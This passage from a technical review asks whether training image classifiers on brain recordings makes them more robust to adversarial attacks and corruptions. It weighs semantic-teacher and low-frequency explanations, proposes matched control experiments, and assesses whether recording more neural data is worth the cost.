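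The classifier was pretrained, probably on ImageNet. If so, it had already learned a good deal about objects before training on the brain target began, and a teacher that only repeated the labels would have added little. To explain the gain, a semantic teacher would have to supply finer information, such as how similar categories are to each other or how much images within a category typically vary.

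### Matching categories instead of images

The 2025 revision of the study, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, suggests that category-level information may be enough to improve robustness. It examines category manifolds, the regions of response space that the images of one category occupy. These regions become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary at successive stages of the human visual system. Networks trained on fMRI data acquired both properties, which predicted how robust the networks became.

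A simple case shows why compactness could help. Suppose that the features of two categories lie within a distance $R$ of their respective centers, and that the centers are $d$ apart. A boundary halfway between them is at least $d/2 - R$ from every image. If changing an image by $\epsilon$ moves its features by at most $K\epsilon$, an attack can succeed only if

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{d/2 - R}{K} .$$

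With $d = 10$, reducing $R$ from 4 to 3 doubles the smallest perturbation that could work. This assumes the sensitivity $K$ stays the same, which training doesn't guarantee.

The researchers then tested manifold guidance, which aligns a network with the brain's category manifolds without requiring a match for each image, according to an abstract by Shao, Zhou and Beck in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session. According to the revised paper, this qualitatively reproduced the rise in robustness across regions. A qualitative match doesn't show how much of the gain the method reproduced, so matching individual images may still add something.

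This result narrows the first of the two questions behind these controls. The target may not need to describe each image as long as it describes the categories. The result also makes the semantic-teacher explanation more plausible, because networks trained to recognize objects learn category structure. The next step would be to apply manifold guidance using manifolds computed from such a network.

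### The missing control

None of these experiments, as far as the published accounts show, compared the brain with a non-brain teacher that carried the same amount of object information. Such a comparison could use the photographs from the scanner experiment:

1. Choose several teachers that never used brain data, including one trained on labels and one trained without them.
2. Record their features for the same 9,841 photographs. Reduce them to the same number of dimensions as the TO responses, and add noise until the noise ceiling matches.
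3. Fit the same ResNet18 predictor to these features, from the same starting weights and with the same number of repeats per image.
4. Train a simple linear classifier to identify the 50 categories from each predictor's outputs. Adjust the teachers until these classifiers are as accurate as the one that uses the TO predictor.
5. Train the final networks at a range of matching strengths, and compare their accuracy under attack at equal clean accuracy.

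The fourth step makes the object information comparable. Without it, a strong teacher could outperform the brain data because it identifies objects better than fMRI allows, or a weak one could do worse because it identifies them less well. Equal category accuracy wouldn't guarantee equal information about how the categories relate to each other, so the experimenter should compare that as well.

Many networks could serve as substitutes for a brain. In another abstract from the Vision Sciences Society session, Conwell and Bonner note that networks with very different architectures, tasks and training images predict activity in the human ventral stream about equally well. Across more than 1,200 networks, they found that a measure of how clearly a network's category manifolds stand out from their own spread was a better guide to its similarity to the brain than its classification accuracy. The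 most accurate classifier may therefore not be the fairest substitute.

The experimenter would also need to measure the teachers' own robustness, because McNeal and Ratan Murty found that networks that predict fMRI equally well can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled.

The same method could test the rise in robustness from V1 to TO. The experimenter would train separate classifiers on targets from an early, a middle and a late layer of one ordinary network. If robustness rose as much from the early layer to the late one as it does from V1 to TO, the V1-to-TO rise would not be evidence of anything specific to brains. If the late layer helped no more than the early one at matched data quality, the fMRI result would be much harder to attribute to a generic semantic teacher.

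## Testing whether reliance on coarse image detail explains the gain

Brain data may make networks more robust just by training them to ignore fine image detail. If so, a blur filter, which requires no brain recordings, should work about as well.

### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of striped patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern with 3.5 cycles has stripes 32 pixels wide and contributes to the overall layout. A pattern with 56 cycles has stripes 2 pixels wide and contributes to texture and sharp edges. The Fourier transform gives each pattern's strength, called its amplitude, and the position of its stripes, called its phase.

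Ignoring fine detail protects against noise because fine detail holds a larger share of the noise's power than of a photograph's. Gaussian noise has the same average power at every frequency $f$, while the power of a natural photograph falls roughly as $1/f^2$. If a filter removes everything above 28 cycles per image from a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, it keeps only about $\pi \cdot 28^2$ of the $224^2$ frequency components. These contain about 5% of the noise energy and about 70% of the photograph's.

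Adversarial perturbations are harder to filter out because the attacker chooses their frequencies. Let $g_L$ and $g_H$ be the low- and high-frequency parts of the loss gradient. Under an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, a small attack raises the loss by about

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\|g_L\|^2+\|g_H\|^2}\ \text{ without the filter, and }\ \epsilon\,\|g_L\|\ \text{ with it.}$$

If fine detail accounts for 90% of the squared gradient, the filter reduces the damage by about two-thirds. But a network trained on filtered images must rely on coarse detail alone and may become more sensitive to it, which would reduce the benefit.

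In an early experiment that fits this reasoning, Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019) trained networks whose convolutional layers discard high frequencies (*Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*). Discarding half of the frequency components lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 93.69% to 92.32%. Networks that discarded more withstood Gaussian noise better. These networks also resisted black-box attacks better than ordinary ones, but not white-box attacks that use gradients. Filtering therefore more plausibly explains gains on noise and black-box tests than gains under white-box attack.

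### Evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies

The frequency explanation draws heavily on *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (2023), by Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the mouse experiment. They inferred which frequencies a network relies on from the spectrum of adversarial perturbations. Because the size of a perturbation is limited, an attacker should concentrate it on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They found that robust networks rely on low frequencies, and Attias and colleagues note that these included networks regularized with neural data.

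The 2023 study also tested blurring directly and, according to Shao and colleagues, found the largest robustness benefit with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation was 1.5 pixels. Placing a fixed low-pass filter, which lets only coarse detail through, in front of the network also improved adversarial robustness. Shao and colleagues caution that such a filter changes the gradients used in both training and white-box attacks. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from smoother gradients.

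Attias and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to networks trained on their thresholded pixel target. They ran the Boundary Attack for 10,000 steps to find the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer. For the regularized networks, these perturbations contained relatively more low-frequency energy than for the unregularized ones. They also sorted the 15 common corruptions by frequency, following the 2023 study:

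- **Low:** snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast.
- **Medium:** four kinds of blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and pixelation.
- **High:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

The regularized networks improved most on the high-frequency group. Their target contained no brain data, so a shift toward low frequencies is not evidence that a network has learned something specific to brains.

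The pixel target probably causes this shift because pixel similarity weights low-frequency components more heavily. The dot product of two images is the same whether computed from their pixels or their Fourier components, so each frequency counts in proportion to its power. With a $1/f^2$ spectrum, a component at 2 cycles per image has about 64 times the power of one at 16 cycles. Two photographs with the same layout are therefore similar by this measure even if their textures differ.

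The monkey results follow a similar pattern. The network that Safarani and colleagues trained on V1 responses improved on noise, blur and digital damage but not on weather effects, all of which are in the low-frequency group. One would expect this if the V1 target had made the network rely less on fine detail.

### The spectral check on the monkey-trained network

Safarani and colleagues tested this possibility by reconstructing images from the activity of the layer they had trained on V1. Starting from a noisy picture $x_0$, they searched for an image $x$ that produced nearly the same activity $f(x)$ but had limited total contrast:

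$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(x_0)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|^2 \le r^2 .$$

With a low limit $r$, the reconstruction can't include everything in the picture, so it keeps whatever affects the layer most. Near the solution, each independent direction of variation in the image is multiplied by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\gamma)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the layer's sensitivity to that direction and $\gamma$ depends on $r$. Directions that hardly affect the layer therefore almost disappear.

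They then made a spectral control by combining the amplitudes of the reconstruction with the phases of the original noisy picture. If the layer were only a frequency filter, the directions in the formula would be the striped patterns. The layer would change the amplitudes of these patterns but not their phases, so the reconstruction would look identical to the control.

The control had more background noise and less emphasis on edges than the reconstruction. In a separate test on 70 undistorted photographs, the reconstructions usually put more of their contrast than the controls did into regions that a model of human attention rated as eye-catching. Safarani and colleagues concluded that frequency filtering could not fully explain what the network was sensitive to, though it might play a part.

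This conclusion is sound but limited. A network that blurred its input and then processed it normally would probably also fail to match its spectral control, because its later layers are not simple filters. Running the check on a blur-trained network would show whether the mismatch is unusual. The check also can't show how much of the robustness gain would remain without the change in frequency sensitivity, because it only measures what the layer responds to. Safarani and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational.

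### Separating frequency from robustness in fMRI-trained networks

In their 2026 study, Shao and colleagues considered two frequency ranges that might explain the robustness of fMRI-trained networks. One was the low range from the earlier work, and the other was a middle band that people use to recognize objects.

The evidence for the middle band comes from Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They measured how much noise 14 people and 76 networks could tolerate in one range of frequencies at a time. People relied on a band one octave wide (its top frequency is twice its bottom one), from about 28 to 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide in octaves. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had even wider bands, so the link between human-like frequency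 use and robustness was already doubtful.

A Gaussian blur doesn't remove the human band completely. The fraction of amplitude that it lets through at $f$ cycles per image is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}{N^2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the image width and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the blur, both in pixels. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $N = 224$, the blur keeps about 50% of the amplitude at 28 cycles and 6% at 56 cycles. The benefit of blurring in earlier studies could therefore have come from the part of the human band that survived.

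Shao and colleagues analyzed the seven networks they had trained on brain regions from V1 to TO for *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, along with that study's untargeted baseline and three other controls. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent at a budget of 4/255 and measured how the energy of the successful perturbations was spread over frequencies.

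Compared with the baseline, networks trained on later brain regions relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles and on the human band, and less on the finest detail. Across the seven brain-trained networks and three controls with targets, the gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the change in reliance on the human band. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the finest octave. The frequency profiles were much the same with other budgets, an $L_2$ attack and the fast gradient sign method.

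These correlations come from ten networks, and the bands' shares of energy are not independent because they must add up to 100%. The measure also omits overall sensitivity. If a network became half as sensitive at every frequency, it would be much harder to fool, but its profile would stay the same.

**Imposing a frequency preference.** Shao and colleagues next trained networks without brain data to prefer particular bands. They replaced some training images with versions in which only the chosen band kept its structure. In the other bands, they kept the amplitudes but mixed the true phase $\phi$ with a random phase $\phi_r$:

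$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the image keeps its structure and 0 where it is fully scrambled. Scrambling a band discourages a network from using it because the band then contains strong but useless patterns.

They trained ResNet18 from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, with five seeds per condition. For most conditions, they scrambled 30% of the training images to create a weak preference and 50% to create a strong one. They tested the networks on unscrambled images, with attack strengths from 1/255 to 7/255.

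| Part of the spectrum left intact | Robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with a stronger preference |
| Below 3.5 cycles | About equal or slightly higher |
| What a blur with $\sigma = 1.5$ would keep | About equal or slightly higher |
| What a mixture of weak and strong blurs would keep | About equal or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
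| Everything except the human band | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by more than when only the human band was scrambled |

Preference for the human band had a 0.98 correlation with robustness, but training networks to have this preference made them easier to fool. The training did increase their reliance on that band, as intended. The combined condition came closest to the frequency profile of the brain-trained networks and still reduced robustness.

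**Comparing the gains directly.** The brain-trained networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks with a closely matched recipe. The network trained with only frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact shifted toward low frequencies about twice as much as the brain-trained networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with the mixture of blurs shifted up to four times as much, and it was about as robust as the network trained on LO, whose own shift was minimal.

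Shao and colleagues conclude that a preference for low frequencies may contribute to the gain but can't account for all of it. If this preference were the main cause, a much larger shift toward low frequencies should have produced a gain at least as large as the best brain target's. This is good evidence about the mechanism, although a moderate shift might work better than an extreme one.

The same result is less favorable to brain data when the mixture of blurs serves as a control. The blurs matched the gain from LO, which was larger than the gains from V1, V2 and V4. Blurring images, without using any recordings, therefore seems able to reproduce the whole gain from early visual areas, though perhaps in a different way. Only the later regions clearly gave a larger gain than the blurs, and TO gave the largest.

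Shao and colleagues also compared the pattern of similarities between images in each network with the pattern in one person's V1, V4 and TO. The frequency-trained networks were mostly no more brain-like than the baseline, although training with the strong mixture of blurs modestly increased similarity to V1 and V4. The brain-trained networks were much closer to the brain, which is unsurprising because their training targets came from the same kind of data. Shao and colleagues suggest that the frequency shift is a side effect of learning how the brain arranges object categories.

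### What blur does to human-likeness

If a network becomes more human-like after training on brain data, blurring its input images might have produced the same gain. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images without retraining the networks. Their main model was a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Error consistency measures how much a network and a person make mistakes on the same images, beyond what chance would produce.

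| | Error consistency with people | Choices based on shape | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Blurred images ($\sigma = 2.5$) | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it approximates the loss of fine detail in human vision when a picture appears for a fifth of a second. Accuracy also fell to the human level, and they show that high error consistency requires roughly human accuracy. None of these measures tests adversarial robustness. But since blurring also strengthens a network's preference for shape, the same preference in fMRI-trained networks is weak evidence that brain data had an effect unless the comparison includes a blurred control.

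In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight architectures on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. These networks were better at predicting the responses of monkey V1 neurons and at resisting most common corruptions than networks trained only on sharp images. Training on blurred images can therefore improve both V1 prediction and robustness, which offers another explanation for the link between the two in the monkey experiment.

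*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that blur training improved recognition of global shape slightly or not at all, and did not make networks combine coarse and fine information as the human visual cortex does.

### Running the test on a brain-trained network

The simplest control is a network with a fixed blur applied to every input during training and testing. Blurring only some of the training images is a weaker test because the network can still use fine detail in the others. When Shao and colleagues blurred only some of the images, the networks became no more robust, and their frequency preferences shifted less precisely than with scrambling.

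The experimenter has to tune the blur for each image size. A blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels halves the amplitude at 28 cycles per image in a 224-pixel image, but at 4 in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. White-box attacks should use gradients computed through the blur, and the experimenter should check the result with attacks that don't use gradients.

Adding the same filter to the brain-trained network also helps, since the four networks then cover every combination of filter and brain target. If brain data still improves robustness when the input is already blurred, it must do more than remove the same fine detail.

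A frequency-matched network allows a closer comparison than a blur filter, which may shift a network's frequency profile much further than brain training does. To make one, the experimenter measures the profile of the brain-trained network, then trains networks on scrambled images until one has the same profile. Both networks should start from the same weights and have similar clean accuracy. The difference in their robustness is the part of the gain that the profile doesn't explain.

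An equally useful reverse experiment would also train the brain-trained network on images with scrambled coarse detail until its frequency profile returned to the baseline's. If the robustness gain remained, the frequency shift would not be necessary for it. If the gain disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because scrambling coarse detail reduces robustness even without brain data.

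**Attacks confined to frequency bands.** If brain data only makes a network ignore fine detail, the network should resist high-frequency attacks better but gain little against low-frequency ones. An experimenter can test this by filtering the perturbation after every attack step:

$$\delta \leftarrow P_\epsilon\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left[M \cdot \mathcal{F}\!\left(\delta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right)\right]\right).$$

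Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $M$ keeps only the chosen band, $\eta$ is the step size and $P_\epsilon$ shrinks the perturbation to fit the budget. An $L_2$ budget works best because shrinking the whole perturbation doesn't change which frequencies it contains. Clipping each pixel separately, as an $L_\infty$ attack does, puts some energy back into the bands that $M$ removed.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides a template: it divides the spectrum into four bands, attacks each network in each band and presents the results as a grid. Networks should be compared within the same band, because an attacker can have far more freedom in one band than in another. In a 224-pixel image, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles contains about 29,600 components per color channel that the attacker can change, while the range below 3.5 cycles contains about 40.

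Low-frequency attacks can expose weaknesses that ordinary attacks miss. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) found that leading adversarially trained defenses were roughly as vulnerable to these attacks as undefended networks, although the perturbations were visible at the budget used. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low- and high-frequency attacks on models that process both images and text each succeeded about 80% of the time at a budget of 8/255.

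The dataset also matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet are much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. The mouse experiment used CIFAR-10 and the monkey experiment used Tiny ImageNet, so the same shift away from fine detail could protect the two networks by different amounts.

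### Interpreting a remaining gain

If a brain-trained network remains more robust than both the best filtered baseline and a frequency-matched network, it has learned something beyond a general preference for coarse detail. A network might learn the same thing without brain data, so the remaining gain must also be tested against a teacher network trained to recognize objects.

Two networks with the same average profile can also use frequencies differently. For example, one might rely on coarse detail for every object, and the other only for animals. So if a gain remains after controlling for the average profile, that profile can't fully explain it, but other differences in how the networks use frequencies still might.

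If no gain remains, the original gain didn't require brain data, at least on the attacks and images tested. This outcome seems more likely for mouse V1 than for late human areas, because mice see much less fine detail than people do, so their responses may act partly as a blur filter. Training on the thresholded pixel target also shifted networks toward low frequencies, and it made them as robust to noise and two black-box attacks as training on the mouse target did.

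## Deciding whether to record more brain data

Before paying for new recordings, a funder would want to know whether a larger brain target makes networks more robust, and whether a control of the same size improves robustness just as much. No published experiment appears to have measured this, but enough recordings already exist to try it first.

### What more data could add

More data can mean more neurons, images or animals, less noise, or recordings from a later brain area, and each changes the target differently.

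Recording more neurons makes a similarity matrix more precise. If the recorded neurons are a random sample of a brain area, the sampling error of each similarity is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. This error is about 0.073 for the 188 neurons in the monkey IT experiment of Dapello, Kar and colleagues, and 0.011 for the 8,000 in a mouse scan. More neurons would probably make an IT target more precise but hardly change the mouse V1 target, which was already stable across the scans of Li and colleagues.

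With a readout, each added neuron is another output to predict. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, estimates how many dimensions of brain activity researchers can measure reliably in worms, zebrafish and mice. This number grows as a power of the neuron count, with exponents from 0.5 to 0.91, so researchers who record ten times as many neurons can measure three to eight times as many dimensions. But a layer with 512 features can represent at most 512 dimensions.

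More images help mainly by improving the response predictor. The matching step may need few images, since pixel targets worked with as few as 100. Extra photographs reveal little about how the brain responds to tiny changes in an image. If images vary in $d$ dimensions, the distance from one image to its nearest neighbor among $n$ others shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. With $d = 50$, ten times as many images bring the nearest one only 4.5% closer. Recording responses to a photograph and to slightly altered copies of it would measure the effect of tiny changes directly.

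More animals show whether a gain depends on the individual, which extra training runs can't do.

Noise matters most when there is no predictor to remove it, and the raw mouse responses gave no comparable boost. If a fraction $f$ of the variance in single responses comes from the image, averaging $r$ showings raises it to

$$f_r = \frac{r f}{1 + (r-1) f}.$$

For $f = 0.1$, ten showings give 0.53. In simulations for the roadmap, a student network became more robust by matching the similarities in a robust teacher's activity, but noise in that activity reduced the benefit, and enough noise eliminated it. The mouse sessions had 6,000 showings each, enough to show 600 images ten times each. Those images form 179,700 pairs, and the averaged responses to them could serve as a target without any predictor. Such a recording would help separate the brain's contribution from the predictor's.

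Recording from a later visual area changes what the training target describes. In the human scans, later regions gave larger gains than early ones, so a modest recording from IT might help more than a huge one from V1.

### The case for large recordings

The roadmap's case centers on digital twins, which are response predictors accurate enough to stand in for brain tissue in simulated experiments. It combines data from ten studies and models the explained share of the predictable variance as

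$$\text{FEVE} = \sigma(a \log t + c),$$

where $t$ is recording time and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reaching 80% would take about 3 hours in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. A single session with current electrodes lasts 3 to 4 hours at most, so V4 would require long-term implants or recordings over several days. These projections apply to images like those used to fit the models.

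A digital twin has a core, which turns images into features, and a readout for each neuron. In the roadmap's fit to one mouse study, the coefficient on the logarithm of the amount of data was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. The core would therefore need about 185 times as much data ($2^{1.13/0.15}$) to gain what a readout gains from twice as much. This is discouraging for co-training, because the core contains the image processing that a classifier could learn from.

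Training a shared core on recordings from several animals reduces the amount of recording needed from a new one. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes such a core for mouse visual cortex. According to the roadmap, researchers trained it on around 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With this core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes did without it. The model also predicted responses to noise patterns and still images, although it was trained on natural video.

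*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, recorded in 323 sessions. Willeke and colleagues trained models on nested sets of 8 to 323 sessions, and predictions kept improving with more data. For example, one model forecast neural activity from the video and the previous second of activity. The correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses rose from 0.25 with 8 sessions to 0.32 with all 323. Increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters helped little, so Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of data is the limiting factor.

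They also call the gains from larger datasets modest, and suggest by analogy with language models that still larger ones might produce new abilities. Their curves don't show such a jump. Some of the improvement is irrelevant to co-training, because a model can get better at predicting a neuron from its neighbors' activity without learning more about the response the image evokes.

Willeke and colleagues describe neural data as costly to collect, and Attias and colleagues call it difficult and expensive to obtain, but neither gives a price. Recording time can stand in for cost. The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes, so waiting for better technology makes more sense for mouse imaging than for electrode recordings in monkeys.

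### Better prediction is not the same as robustness

None of these scaling curves measures robustness. Better prediction is a poor proxy for it, as McNeal and Ratan Murty showed with fMRI predictors that were fragile.

Models that predict mouse V1 equally well can differ internally. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight digital twins of mouse V1 trained on the same recordings. Two had nearly identical prediction scores (0.527 and 0.533), but a simple classifier trained to identify the orientation of stripes from each twin's features reached 78% accuracy for one and 61% for the other. Across all eight, better predictors tended to have more informative features and eigenspectra closer to those reported for mouse V1. More data might therefore improve a target in ways that matter for robustness, but the study varied the architecture, not the amount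 of data.

The 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition scored visual robustness and neural prediction separately. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham and Dao (2026) describe winning on robustness with a network that had two convolutional layers and on neural prediction with one that had 16. The entries differed in more than depth, but the result is a reason not to use one score to predict the other.

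### What existing robustness results say about size

In the mouse experiment, the closest existing test, a target from one scan made networks about as robust to noise as the average of eight scans did. This suggests that recording more V1 neurons of the same kind adds little. But the experiment wasn't designed to make this comparison, the matching strengths differed slightly, and there were few training runs.

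Comparing separate studies doesn't help. The roadmap lists the following datasets and gains in accuracy over a baseline.

| Recordings | Neurons | Images | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1, for a fixed V1-like first stage | 102 | 450 | Strong gradient attack | 37.1% |
| Macaque IT | 188 | 2,880 | Very weak gradient attack | 20.9% |
| Macaque V1, with a readout | 458 | 24,075 | Common corruptions | 9.0% |
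| Mouse V1 | 8,000 | 5,100 | Gaussian noise | 22.5% |

The smallest dataset accompanies the largest gain, but the networks, methods and tests all differ, so the table can't serve as a scaling curve.

The roadmap's simulations vary the amount of data, using an adversarially trained network in place of the brain. Students that matched this teacher were more robust at every dataset size. At the smallest size, accuracy under attack was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with matching and 68% with adversarial training. Adding matching to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Because the teacher was designed to be robust, these figures show how much robustness the method can transfer, but don't measure how much a brain would provide. The roadmap describes the direct path from neural data to robustness as "rather narrow" and argues that future studies should use robust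 networks as their baseline.

The money could also be spent on training with more ordinary photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2% lower with ten times as much data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times as large. To justify its cost, brain data would have to be far more valuable per image than ordinary photographs, which is possible but has not been demonstrated.

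### The experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would measure robustness at several dataset sizes, with a matched control at each one:

1. Choose existing recordings in which many neurons responded to the same images. Draw nested subsets of 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 neurons.
2. Fit a new response predictor at each size, so that any improvement in the predictor counts.
3. At each size, build the simulated-neuron control described earlier with the same number of neurons. For IT, use units from an object-recognition network instead.
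4. Tune the matching strength separately for each target and size, then compare robustness to white-box attacks at equal clean accuracy.
5. Repeat the experiment with the number of neurons fixed, varying first the images and then the repeats.

If robustness rises as more recorded neurons are added, the cause could be the extra brain data or just a less noisy target, since noise averages out over more neurons. A control with simulated neurons, run at every size, helps separate these explanations. Adding simulated neurons also makes the target less noisy, so if noise is the only cause, robustness should rise in the control too. A pixel target can't serve as this control because it has no neurons to add.

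The quantity to watch is the gap between the curves,

$$G(n) = R_{\text{brain}}(n) - R_{\text{control}}(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n ,$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons and $b$ is the change in the gap each time that number doubles. Only a positive $b$ supports recording more neurons to improve robustness.

| Brain curve | Control curve | What it means for new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat, at the same level | They offer no robustness benefit |
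| Flat | Flat, but lower | There is a brain-data effect, but existing recordings already provide it |
| Rising | Rising in parallel | More data helps, but simulated data helps as much |
| Rising | Rising more slowly, or flat | They should increase the brain-data effect |
| Rising | Rising faster | Brain data is most useful when data is scarce |
| Flat, then rising at the largest size | Flat | There may be a threshold, which needs confirming with other animals |

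A funder could still bet that robustness starts to improve only with more brain data than the largest dataset contains. A flat curve can't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

The gap between the brain target and the control can widen even when the control reproduces most of the gain. If the brain target's gain grows from 10 to 20 points while the control's grows from 8 to 16, the gap doubles from 2 points to 4, but the control still reproduces 80% of the gain. New recordings would help in this case, but most of the improvement would be available without them.

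The experiment needs enough training runs to detect a slope. If accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, five runs per condition give each gap a standard error of about 2.5 points. Across the six sizes, the standard error of the slope $b$ is then about 0.6, so the gap would have to widen by roughly 6 points in total to be distinguishable from noise. Twenty runs per condition would halve the widening needed. Each run should use newly drawn subsets of neurons, because the choice of neurons also adds uncertainty.

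Testing every combination of six sizes, two targets and six matching strengths, with five runs of each, requires 360 networks. At the 34 minutes per network that Attias and colleagues report, training them would take about 204 hours on one processor, plus the time to fit the predictors. This is little work compared with a new recording program.

### How robust the neurons are

Brain data might have a limited amount of robustness to teach. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this in macaque IT. They measured the sensitivity of each recording site as

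$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation across clean images. Since nobody can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design perturbations. They showed these to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days.

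The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones. The sensitivity measured in IT is a lower bound because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the neurons. At the smallest budget, $\epsilon = 1$, the typical change was about two-thirds of a gray step per pixel value, and people trying to detect it were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At $\epsilon = 10$, altered images from a site's least preferred category drove it to 310 spikes per second on average, more than the 216 for images from its favorite category.

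Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that perception seems robust when the individual neurons behind it are not. They suggested that either primate recognition is less robust than people think, or the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons across many neurons or at a later stage.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They assume that the perturbations didn't fool the monkey, and that information about categories must therefore be spread over many neurons. Their objection is sound, because if a decision averages 1,000 sites and an attack moves one of them by 3 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.003 standard deviations. But an attacker could target the decision itself, and the IT experiment didn't test that. Lonnqvist and colleagues call for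 behavioral tests and larger recordings, since a few neurons may miss much of a distributed code.

Later work tested both neural populations and behavior. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtle image changes pushed groups of about ten IT sites toward chosen activity patterns in three monkeys. The intended shift was typically about two and a half times as large as the unintended one. Small image changes can steer a pattern across several sites, but a whole perceptual decision involves far more than ten sites.

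In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design image perturbations, then asked people to sort the perturbed images into nine animal categories. At $\epsilon = 30$, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as the networks'.

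A budget of 30 is large, however, since it allows changes of about 20 gray steps per pixel value. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which pasting in another object could fool people at budgets above 20. Some participants may therefore have correctly named what the altered picture now showed. Still, if the factor of two is roughly right, human vision's lead over adversarially trained networks is smaller than many proponents of brain data assume.

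Brains and adversarially trained networks may also achieve robustness in different ways. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks resembled one another but diverged from macaque V4 and IT. Training on brain data might then add something that adversarial training lacks, which is another reason to test the two together.

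These results support recording a different kind of data rather than just more of it. Current targets contain responses to clean images only, so they don't show directly which small changes the brain ignores. The roadmap recommends recording responses to adversarial images, and the IT experiments show this is feasible. A matched control network would train on the same adversarial images without the brain responses, because the images alone could make a network more robust.

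### Recordings as neuroscience

Large recordings are valuable for neuroscience whether or not they make classifiers more robust. The MICrONS dataset, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, combines responses from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with a reconstruction of their wiring. Researchers can use a digital twin of that dataset to study how a neuron's role in vision relates to its anatomy and connections. Questions like these can justify recording more neurons. If researchers also propose the recordings as a way to make classifiers more robust, they should include the scaling experiment in the proposal, starting with existing data.
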